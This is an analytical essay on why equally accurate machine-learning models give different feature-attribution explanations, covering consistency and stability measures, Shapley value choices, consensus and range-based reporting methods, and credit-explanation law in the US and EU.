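People who rely on explanations usually want them to agree. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) imagines a student who a model predicts will do badly in an exam. The student hears one day that chapter 5 is the problem, and the next that chapter 5 is fine but the videos for chapter 3 need attention. Swamy also asked 15 learning scientists about two sources that both identify a student as struggling but give different reasons. All 15 could believe this of two teaching assistants, but three could not imagine it of two models with the same design. As the reasons diverged, their trust in the models fell, while their trust in the assistants stayed about the same. Subhash and colleagues warn that if explanations are unstable, an attacker can change the reason the software shows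 by making an imperceptible change to the input.

Researchers disagree about whether more consistent or more stable explanations are better. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec mention only the method as a cause of variation, so on their account a low score on either property seems to reflect a flaw in the method. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Molnar considers consistency desirable only between models that rely on similar relationships, but considers stability desirable in all cases.

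Watson and colleagues attribute inconsistent explanations to the trained models. They treat consistency as a sign that a model is robust, and low consistency as a sign that models learn different features in each training run, some of them spurious. They cite a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise a metal token which radiologists placed beside the patient. The token showed which hospital had taken the X-ray, which helped the model predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

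The example does not support their reading very well. The token was useful throughout those data, so retrained networks would probably all have found it, and their explanations would have agreed. Inconsistent explanations can also point to genuine signs of disease, for example if one network relies on the lungs and another on the heart. Watson and colleagues accept this possibility, but want a model to learn every relevant sign. If the explanations are accurate, inconsistency shows that the training did not determine which features a network would use.

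Re Depaolini and Hasson, who wanted to use networks to learn how people judge images, take the narrower position that consistency is necessary for that purpose but not sufficient.

### An explanation that never changes

An explanation can be perfectly consistent and stable but uninformative. If a bank's software told every applicant that income contributed 0.3 and existing debt 0.2, whichever model the bank used, the explanation would be the same across models and across similar applicants. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes this objection to the local Lipschitz measure, which gives a perfect score to a single explanation for all instances, however wrong it is.

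Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tried it out. For models that read a series of measurements over time, they scored stability as

$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between the explanations at consecutive time steps. They also scored usefulness with an $R^2$ based on the top-ranked features, for which 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

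| Explanation | Stability over time | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature multiplied by its gradient | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution, the same every time | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability, their term for stability under several kinds of change, is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The table supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but counts against the claim that it is necessary, because the most useful explanation was the least stable. Some change in the explanations is expected, since the inputs change between time steps. Their preferred method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction on every dataset in their main comparison. They say that MCIR, unlike a constant, responds to the model and the input, which may be true but cannot be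 determined from the stability score.

One could try to exclude constant explanations by requiring the contributions to add up, as Shapley values do, to the difference between the instance's score and the average score. This isn't enough. A method could simply divide the difference equally among all $d$ features:

$$E_i(f,x)=\frac{f(x)-\bar f}{d}.$$

An explanation method could divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score equally among the features. With a score of 0.80, an average of 0.50 and three features, each feature would get 0.10. Any two models with the same score for the applicant and the same average would get identical explanations, and similar applicants with similar scores would get similar ones. But the explanations would contain no information about which features mattered. Excluding this method requires a condition on fidelity, such as giving zero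 to any feature the model ignores.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for using robustness to find faithful explanations. It argues that several interpretations can fit the same behaviour, and that robust ones should help researchers find those that reflect the model's real reasoning and the points on which these agree. This seems reasonable for choosing among explanations that have already passed a test of fidelity, but without such a test, the most robust candidate is an explanation that never changes.

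### When a faithful explanation has to change

Molnar considers high stability desirable except when a small change in the input strongly changes the prediction. This exception is too narrow. In the example where the score is the higher of two credit ratings, the gradient correctly jumps between two nearly identical applicants who get the same score. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* likewise says that such a jump may reveal information about the model's decision boundary and is not necessarily a weakness of the method.

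*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) puts this more generally. No explanation can be as faithful, robust, smooth and simple as possible all at once, unless the model's gradient is the same everywhere, as in a linear model. A small calculation shows how faithfulness and robustness conflict. Let two neighbouring instances have the gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(0,1)$, and let a program choose the explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ that minimise

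$$\|E_1-g_1\|^2+\|E_2-g_2\|^2+\lambda\|E_1-E_2\|^2.$$

The first two terms penalise departures from the gradients and the last penalises instability. The solution is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\Bigl(1+\tfrac{1}{1+2\lambda},\;1-\tfrac{1}{1+2\lambda}\Bigr),$$

with the two numbers swapped for $E_2$. If $\lambda$ is 0, the explanations are the gradients themselves. If it is 1, they are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). As $\lambda$ grows, both approach (1/2, 1/2), which is perfectly stable and equally wrong for both instances.

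More stability can also make an explanation more faithful, depending on how large a change it is supposed to cover. *Infidelity* measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot E(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $I$ is a random change subtracted from the instance. Suppose an explanation gives a feature a weight of 1, but lowering the feature by 0.10 lowers the score by only 0.01. The explanation predicted a fall of 0.10, so the squared error is 0.09², or 0.0081.

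*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) considers the worst infidelity in a small region around an instance. If the explanation changes much more than the model does within that region, the worst infidelity cannot be low. Making the explanation more stable may then also make it more faithful. This suggests that an explanation should change about as much as the model's behaviour does, over changes of the size that matter to the user, rather than be as stable as possible. An applicant who might improve a rating by 0.10 needs a more stable explanation than an engineer looking for the exact point at which the model switches from one rating to the other.

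### Explaining a model or learning about the world

Some people want to know why a model made a prediction, while others use the model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee used this distinction to choose between marginal Shapley values, which fill in hidden features from the whole dataset, and conditional ones, which fill them in based on the features already revealed.

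One of their models predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal values gave BMI no credit, while conditional values gave it some because it is correlated with features that the model did use. Crediting BMI is an error if the values are meant to describe the model's inputs, but it could help someone who suspects that a model is using other features as stand-ins for a sensitive one.

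Their experiment on loans favoured marginal values. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But for a linear model this had to happen. The marginal value of a feature is

$$\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i),$$

its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the log-odds of default fall when the feature is set to its average. No other order could do better.

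Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, which favoured conditional values, combined real measurements of 1,000 genes with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They got a similar benefit from marginal values by switching to a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. This took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours.

Someone who wants to explain a model has no reason to value consistency for its own sake. Two models that use different features should get different explanations, and a method that makes them look alike hides what the user wanted to know. Consistency is a fair requirement only for models whose outputs match each other on every possible input. Stability is desirable to the extent that the model itself treats similar inputs similarly.

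Someone who wants to learn about the world has more reason to value consistency. If equally good models give conflicting accounts of the same disease or the same set of human judgments, they can't all be right. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore see the weak agreement between their architectures as the main obstacle to drawing conclusions about people. They accept that one of the architectures may still have the right explanation. An explanation can therefore be right even when other models don't agree with it, but we can't know that it is right without that agreement.

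Their results also show why consistency is not enough. The VGG networks' heatmaps hardly changed with retraining, yet their predictions followed people's ratings of image quality more closely than the authenticity ratings they were trained on. ResNet152 was equally consistent and had the largest errors of all six architectures. EfficientNetB3 was less consistent, but after controlling for quality, its predictions were more closely related to authenticity than ResNet152's (0.20 against 0.15). The images with the most consistent heatmaps did not get clearly better predictions either.

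Agreement can also come from the explanation method. In the earlier example, the outcome is the average of two features plus noise, and the features have a correlation of 0.98. Three linear models predict this outcome almost equally well. If the features are normally distributed, the models' Shapley values for an instance with both features one unit above average are:

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
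|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first feature | (0.99, 0) | (0.505, 0.485) |
| Uses only the second feature | (0, 0.99) | (0.485, 0.505) |
| Uses both | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

For the model that uses only the first feature, revealing that feature first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.99, and the second feature then adds nothing. Revealing the second feature first raises the expected output to 0.97, because the second feature predicts the first almost perfectly, and the first then adds only 0.02. Averaged over the two orders, the first feature contributes 0.505 and the second 0.485.

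The conditional values are consistent across the models and close to the truth that both features matter equally, but their agreement is hardly evidence that both features matter rather than the first alone. If the outcome depended only on the first feature, a model that used only that feature would be right, and its conditional values would still be almost equal. Agreement between models is evidence about the world only if the method would have revealed a disagreement, as marginal values would have here.

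Later work has not settled which values suit which purpose. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal values for debugging and discovering mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts. In the gene experiment, however, conditional values did better at finding causes. Sarpong and Commey also report that Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer conditional values for risk management, because marginal values can give strongly correlated features implausibly large contributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes a similar disagreement over features such as BMI that affect a prediction only through other features. Some researchers want an explanation to include this indirect influence, and others find including it paradoxical.

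*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes separating the part of a Shapley value that comes from the model from the part that comes from dependence between features, and reporting both. For the model that uses only the first feature, a rough way to do this is to subtract the marginal values from the conditional ones. The result is (−0.485, 0.485), which means the correlation moves 0.485 of the credit from the first feature to the second. A reader who sees both parts can tell that the three models differ and that the data can hardly distinguish between them.

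### Consistency without stability, and the reverse

Consistency and stability also vary independently. Each cell of this table describes two models whose scores match for every applicant in the data, and the explanations are the models' gradients.

| | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
| **High consistency** | Two copies of one linear model | Two models that both use the higher of ratings 1 and 2 |
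| **Low consistency** | One linear model uses declared income, the other uses an identical payslip income | One model uses the higher of ratings 1 and 2, the other uses the higher of ratings 3 and 4, which duplicate them |

The gradients correctly describe how each model responds to small changes, so a faithful explanation can be consistent, stable, both or neither. The same is true of a useless explanation. The constant explanation belongs in the top left cell, and random numbers belong in the bottom right.

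Across the architectures Watson and colleagues tested, the consistency of SHAP explanations had a correlation of 0.4 with infidelity, which measures an explanation's error, and −0.3 with sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The more consistent architectures therefore had, if anything, less faithful explanations, though slightly more stable ones.

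Neither figure is strong evidence. Watson and colleagues report SHAP consistency for only nine architectures, and with nine points a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Eight of the nine scored between 0 and 0.34 for consistency, so the support vector machine, at 0.94, must have strongly influenced both correlations. That model was also the least accurate of those trained on handwritten digits.

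Watson and colleagues infer that fidelity measures cannot detect inconsistency, and that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the models. The inference is sound, but a weak correlation does not show that the explanations are faithful. The correlation could be just as weak if they were all about equally unfaithful.

### Finding the source of a difference

The cause of a difference decides whether it is a problem, and a few extra runs can usually narrow it down. The procedure uses the same distance measure throughout:

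1. Explain the same instance with the same model several times, changing only the explanation method's random seed.
2. Keep the model and explain several very similar instances.
3. Retrain the model with different seeds and explain the original instance again.

The distances in steps 2 and 3 include the noise from step 1. With squared distances and independent runs, the effects add up, so the noise can be subtracted:

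$$\text{effect of retraining}=\overline{D^2}_{\text{retrained}}-\overline{D^2}_{\text{repeated}}.$$

Suppose the average squared distance between explanations is 0.010 across repeated runs, 0.012 across similar instances and 0.050 across retrained models. Retraining then accounts for 0.040 of the 0.050, or 80%, while moving to a similar instance adds only 0.002 to the 0.010 from repeated runs.

If most of the difference between explanations comes from repeated runs, the method needs more samples. If it comes from comparing similar instances, the next step is to change the features named in each explanation and see whether the model responds as the explanations imply. If it does, the difference reflects the model's behavior. If most of the difference comes from retraining, the next step is to check whether the models still give the instance the same score, because explanations are expected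 to differ when the scores do.

The first step is easy to skip without noticing. Watson and colleagues compared some networks with themselves and found a distance of exactly 0 on several measures, which suggests they used the same set of explanations twice. Comparing a set of explanations with itself cannot reveal any noise.

Swamy carried out the first and third steps on data from four large online courses, using models that predicted from students' clicks whether they would pass. For each course, Swamy trained five neural networks that differed only in their random seed and explained their predictions for 100 students. The networks' average balanced accuracy was 0.93 to 0.98. The explanations came from the contrastive explanation method, which looks for the smallest changes that would alter a prediction. Swamy then took the best network for each course and explained its predictions for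 the same students five times, using a different seed for the method each time.

Changing the model's seed affected the explanations far more than changing the method's seed did. In one course, the time a student spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.00 in one network and 0.34 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In two of the courses, changing the method's seed had almost no effect. This is partly because the method searches by following gradients, which may involve little randomness.

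With LIME and SHAP, both seeds caused considerable variation, and on Hwang and colleagues' larger datasets, the choice of background data for SHAP mattered more than retraining. The main source of variation therefore depends on the method and the data, and has to be measured again for each new combination. A fidelity test should accompany the measurement, because an explanation that never changes would show no variation at any step, even if it misrepresented the model.

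## What can be done when equally good models give different reasons?

In the recidivism example from Thackshanaramana, five models label the same defendant high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression. If both attributions are faithful, running the explanation method again won't settle which reason is the main one. Someone still has to decide what to tell the defendant, the judge, or a researcher studying what predicts reoffending, and they don't all need the same answer.

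### Report how far the models agree

Thackshanaramana proposes attaching a reliability score to each explanation. For $k$ models that give an instance the same label, the score is the average Spearman's correlation between their explanations over all pairs of models:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(E(f_i,x),E(f_j,x)\bigr).$$

Thackshanaramana considers it safe to report an explanation with confidence when the score is above 0.7. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the explanation is tentative and should come with a warning. Below 0.5, nobody should treat any single explanation as definitive. To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It did in 89.2% of cases scoring above 0.7 and 34.1% of those scoring below 0.5.

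So the score seems to be informative. But Thackshanaramana set the thresholds on the same datasets, so the figures may be less favourable on new data, as the paper acknowledges. They are also hard to interpret because the paper does not define agreement alongside them.

For the defendant, Thackshanaramana reports a score of 0.38 and would send the case to a human reviewer. This is doubtful because the paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two attributions, but the listed values give about 0.66. If the other pairs of models agree about as well, the defendant belongs in the middle band.

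A high score also doesn't guarantee that the models share a main reason. If two models rank the seven features of the recidivism data identically except for swapping the top two, the correlation is still about 0.96. A court could then report prior convictions as the main reason "with confidence" while an equally good model ranks age first. Reporting how many of the models share the top feature would also help.

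The score also depends on which models are compared. Suppose two models' explanations have a correlation of 0.2, so $R$ is 0.2. If a developer adds two near-copies of one of them, three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and the other three stay at 0.2. $R$ rises to 0.6, although nothing has changed for the person concerned. Thackshanaramana's set has four tree models and one linear model, so agreement among the trees influences the score more than agreement between the trees and the linear model.

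Different explanations may be complementary views of the same evidence, in which case low agreement is no cause for concern. Thackshanaramana argues against this reading because complementary views would differ in a regular, interpretable way, whereas the agreement score is high for some instances and low for others. It is not clear why this variation counts against complementarity, since a linear model and a tree model should differ most on instances where features interact.

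### Keep only what every good model supports

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose reporting only what all good models agree on. Both of the defendant's attributions rank prior convictions and age above charge degree and sex, but they disagree about the order within each pair. The defendant would therefore learn only that prior convictions and age mattered more than charge degree and sex. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

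Laberge and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five small neural networks trained on artificial data. At the point they explained, features $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter equally by construction, and $x_4$ has no effect. Nevertheless, $x_2$ had the larger Shapley value in four of the networks and in the average of all five (4.65 against 3.90). The remaining network had the second-lowest test error. The partial order leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked, puts both above $x_3$, and omits $x_4$ because the sign of its contribution differed between networks.

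They require unanimity partly because majority votes can go round in circles. Suppose three models rank an applicant's features like this:

- income, debt, savings
- debt, savings, income
- savings, income, debt

Two of the three models rank income above debt, two rank debt above savings, and two rank savings above income, so no single ranking satisfies all three majorities. Statements that hold for all three models can't conflict in this way.

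A Rashomon set usually contains infinitely many models, so nobody can check them one by one. Instead, Laberge and colleagues search for the model in the set that least supports a statement. If the statement holds for that model, it holds for every model in the set. For linear models with squared error, the search reduces to a formula.

Take the earlier example in which the outcome is the average of two features plus noise, for an instance with both features one unit above average. The best model gives each feature a contribution of 0.5. If the error may rise by a fraction $\varepsilon$ and the features have a correlation of $\rho$, each contribution can lie anywhere in the range

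$$0.5\pm\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

| Correlation | Allowed rise in error | Contribution of each feature | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.86 to 1.14 |
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.93 to 1.07 |
| 0.98 | 1% | −0.003 to 1.003 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

In the last row, all good models agree that the two features together raise the prediction by about 1, but not that the first feature raises it at all. With half the tolerance, they agree that each feature raises it. How many statements all good models agree on therefore depends on the tolerance, which the data do not determine. Laberge and colleagues plot the number of these statements against the tolerance and look for a value that could be increased slightly without losing many of them.

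For random forests, they train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made from at least $m$ of them. A feature's lowest possible contribution in such a forest is the average of its $m$ lowest contributions in single trees, which can be found simply by sorting the single-tree contributions.

Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, the proprietary risk score used in some American courts. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior convictions had received a score of 6 out of 10, while a 54-year-old white man with three prior convictions had received a 3. They trained models to imitate the scores and examined why the two men's predictions differed. In the best model, age and race both raised the younger man's prediction relative to the older man's. When they allowed the training objective to be up to 2% worse, some models gave race a negative contribution, but age still made the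 largest positive contribution in every model.

This is evidence that the scores can be roughly imitated without counting race against the younger man, but not that COMPAS works that way. The imitations used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137 factors, and their typical error was about two points on a ten-point scale. A consensus explanation would leave race out, and a reader could easily mistake that omission for a finding that race played no part.

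The method has two other limits. Laberge and colleagues can apply it to linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression (a smooth nonlinear method) and random forests, but not to neural networks, and only within one model class at a time. The defendant's two models come from different classes, so the method would not cover their disagreement. In a test on house prices, Laberge and colleagues also removed strongly correlated features first, because they suspected these would increase disagreement. With such features left in, as they are in most real applications, the models might agree on much less.

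### Report a range of importance

A researcher who wants to know how much a feature matters overall, and not for one person, can use a related method. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as

$$MR(f)=\frac{\text{error after scrambling the feature}}{\text{error before scrambling}}.$$

Scrambling a feature means giving each instance the feature's value from another, randomly chosen instance. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling leaves the model's error unchanged, and a reliance of 2 means that it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance of any model in the Rashomon set.

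In the example with a correlation of 0.98, the best model's reliance on the first feature is 1.5. That reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the second feature and 2.94 for a model that uses only the first. All three models have errors within 1% of each other, so the range of reliance on the first feature is about 1 to 3. Reporting the value from only one model would imply more precision than the data can support.

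Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version, which swaps values only between instances that match on the other features. Here it gives 1.04 for the model that uses only the first feature, and 1.02 for the best model. Both values are close to 1 because the first feature contains very little information that the second lacks. A researcher can see from the two ranges together that a good model needs at least one of the features but hardly ever both.

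Like Laberge and colleagues, they studied COMPAS through models that imitate its scores. They conclude that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their good imitations relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company can check.

Calculating the range is difficult for complex models, and Fisher and colleagues leave it as an open problem for neural networks. Rui Xin, Chudi Zhong and colleagues made it easier for small decision trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), by finding a way to list every good tree instead of estimating the set from a sample. Jon Donnelly, Srikar Katta and colleagues, in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), repeated such an analysis on many resampled versions of the data. This gives a distribution of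 importance for each feature that reflects both the choice of model and chance differences in which records the data included.

### Combine the models and explain the combination

A developer can average the models' predictions and explain the average instead of choosing between models. Re Depaolini and Hasson did this with all 60 of their image networks, ten for each of six architectures. The average had a correlation of 0.73 with people's authenticity ratings, compared with 0.64 for a typical network of the best single architecture. Averaging only the ten networks of that architecture would have raised the correlation to just 0.67 or so, because their predictions were so similar. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining architectures, which suggests that different architectures use different helpful cues.

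Explaining the combination of all 60 networks with pixel masking took hours per image, because it needs about nine million runs. LIME needs only about 72,000. Its linear model predicted the combination's output fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.6 to 0.7), but its heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 with those from pixel masking. Re Depaolini and Hasson concluded that LIME was not an adequate substitute. They produced pixel-masking heatmaps for only a small sample of images, so it remains unclear whether the combination's explanations are better than those of its members or just different.

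An averaged model's Shapley values are the average of its members' Shapley values, if all use the same background data. For an approved applicant, the two lenders' models that weigh a job and a guarantor differently had Shapley values of (0.225, 0.075) and (0.075, 0.225). Averaging the models gives (0.15, 0.15), which correctly explains the averaged model but is wrong for either lender's own model.

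Averaging also does not remove the arbitrary choice. If we average the defendant's two attributions, prior convictions get 0.335 and age gets 0.33. Another tree model would probably shift the average towards prior convictions, and another linear model would probably shift it towards age. Averaging many retrained versions of one model is easier to defend, because the differences between them are random and average out as the number of versions grows.

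### Offer more than one explanation

A company could also show people several explanations and say that each comes from an equally good model. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) presents a similar idea. It defines a Rashomon explanation set as all explanations that are close to the true relationships in the data and help a model make near-optimal predictions.

Li's system, RashomonLLM, uses a language model in three roles:

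1. One agent reads labelled examples and writes rules, such as that a high balance makes a customer more likely to leave the bank if the customer joined recently.
2. Another predicts new cases from those rules.
3. A third examines the errors and rewrites the instructions for the first.

The cycle repeats until the rules stop changing. Li runs it many times with reworded instructions, hiding a random 20% of the features in each round to find different patterns across runs.

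The system made correct predictions for 92.1% of bank customers, compared with 90.2% for the winning entry in a public competition. On records from a live-streaming platform, it predicted clicks with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised model. When Li replaced the rules with uninformative text of the same length, accuracy on the streaming data fell to 71.1%, so the content of the rules mattered. Removing the features that the rules ranked highly also reduced accuracy more than removing those ranked highly by competing explanation methods.

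Combining many explanations improved accuracy only slightly. On the streaming data, accuracy rose from 75.5% with a single explanation to 77.1% with 50. Using more than 50 made no further difference.

Users never see the set, because Li merges it into one explanation that keeps the claims appearing in more than half of the runs. This can preserve an error that most models share. Four of Laberge and colleagues' five networks wrongly ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, so a majority vote would have kept the error that requiring unanimity removed.

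A unanimity rule also suits Li's own demonstration, in which five types of model learned an artificial credit score with four features. The SHAP explanations for all five ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second. They differed only in the order of late payments and credit utilisation, whose true importances were almost equal (24 and 25). A partial order would have kept the rankings shared by all five and left those two features unordered.

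RashomonLLM is also of little help to the defendant, because it looks for patterns in the data and makes its own predictions rather than explaining a decision another model has already made. Li leaves to future work whether people find the explanations useful, so we can't learn from these tests how anyone would react to several competing reasons. The learning scientists Swamy asked trusted models less as their reasons diverged. That reaction might be appropriate, but it gives companies a motive to show only one reason.

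### Explain only the model that made the decision

A person refused a loan may not care what other models would have produced. The lender used one model, and a faithful explanation of that model is the true account of the decision, which is mostly how it is treated in law.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, those reasons must relate to factors that the lender's scoring system scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender therefore cannot give a consensus explanation that omits the deployed model's main factor because it matters less in other models, or explain an average of models that it never used.

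The rule still leaves room for different answers. The commentary accepts more than one way to pick the principal reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 60 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
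|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 75 | 60 |

The main reason for an applicant's score can depend on the comparison group, even when the model stays the same. This applicant lost 20 points on income and 10 on debt compared with all applicants, but only 5 on income and 10 on debt compared with those who just passed. Income is therefore the main reason in the first comparison, and debt is the main reason in the second. Choosing the comparison group is similar to choosing the background data for Shapley values.

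The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

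Explanations of that kind are sometimes more consistent than attributions. The two lenders with different weights for a job and a guarantor make the same decision about every possible applicant. Both would therefore tell someone with only a job that a guarantor would have changed the outcome, even though their Shapley values differ. But two models that agree only on past records can give conflicting advice about changes that those records do not contain.

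Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on AI systems in most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these high-risk uses until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions, but it included the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and delaying those would make it unclear whether anyone could rely on Article 86 in the meantime.

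None of these laws requires a lender to reveal that another equally accurate model would have given a different reason. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), by Marc-Etienne Brunet, Ashton Anderson and Richard Zemel, reports that on three risk-assessment datasets, models with very similar overall performance could give the same person inconsistent and even contradictory Shapley explanations. Disagreement between the models' predictions was not a reliable guide to disagreement between their explanations. A lender whose candidate models make the same prediction about an applicant therefore can't assume that they would give the same reasons.

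A truthful explanation can depend on a choice the applicant never hears about. In the census data, sex was typically a top reason in logistic regression but not in XGBoost, so a company that would rather not mention sex could deploy XGBoost. Its explanations would be accurate, and the 200 people in Thackshanaramana's comparison would get the same labels as before. A regulator could guard against this by asking companies to record which models they considered, how those models' reasons differed, and why they chose the one they did.
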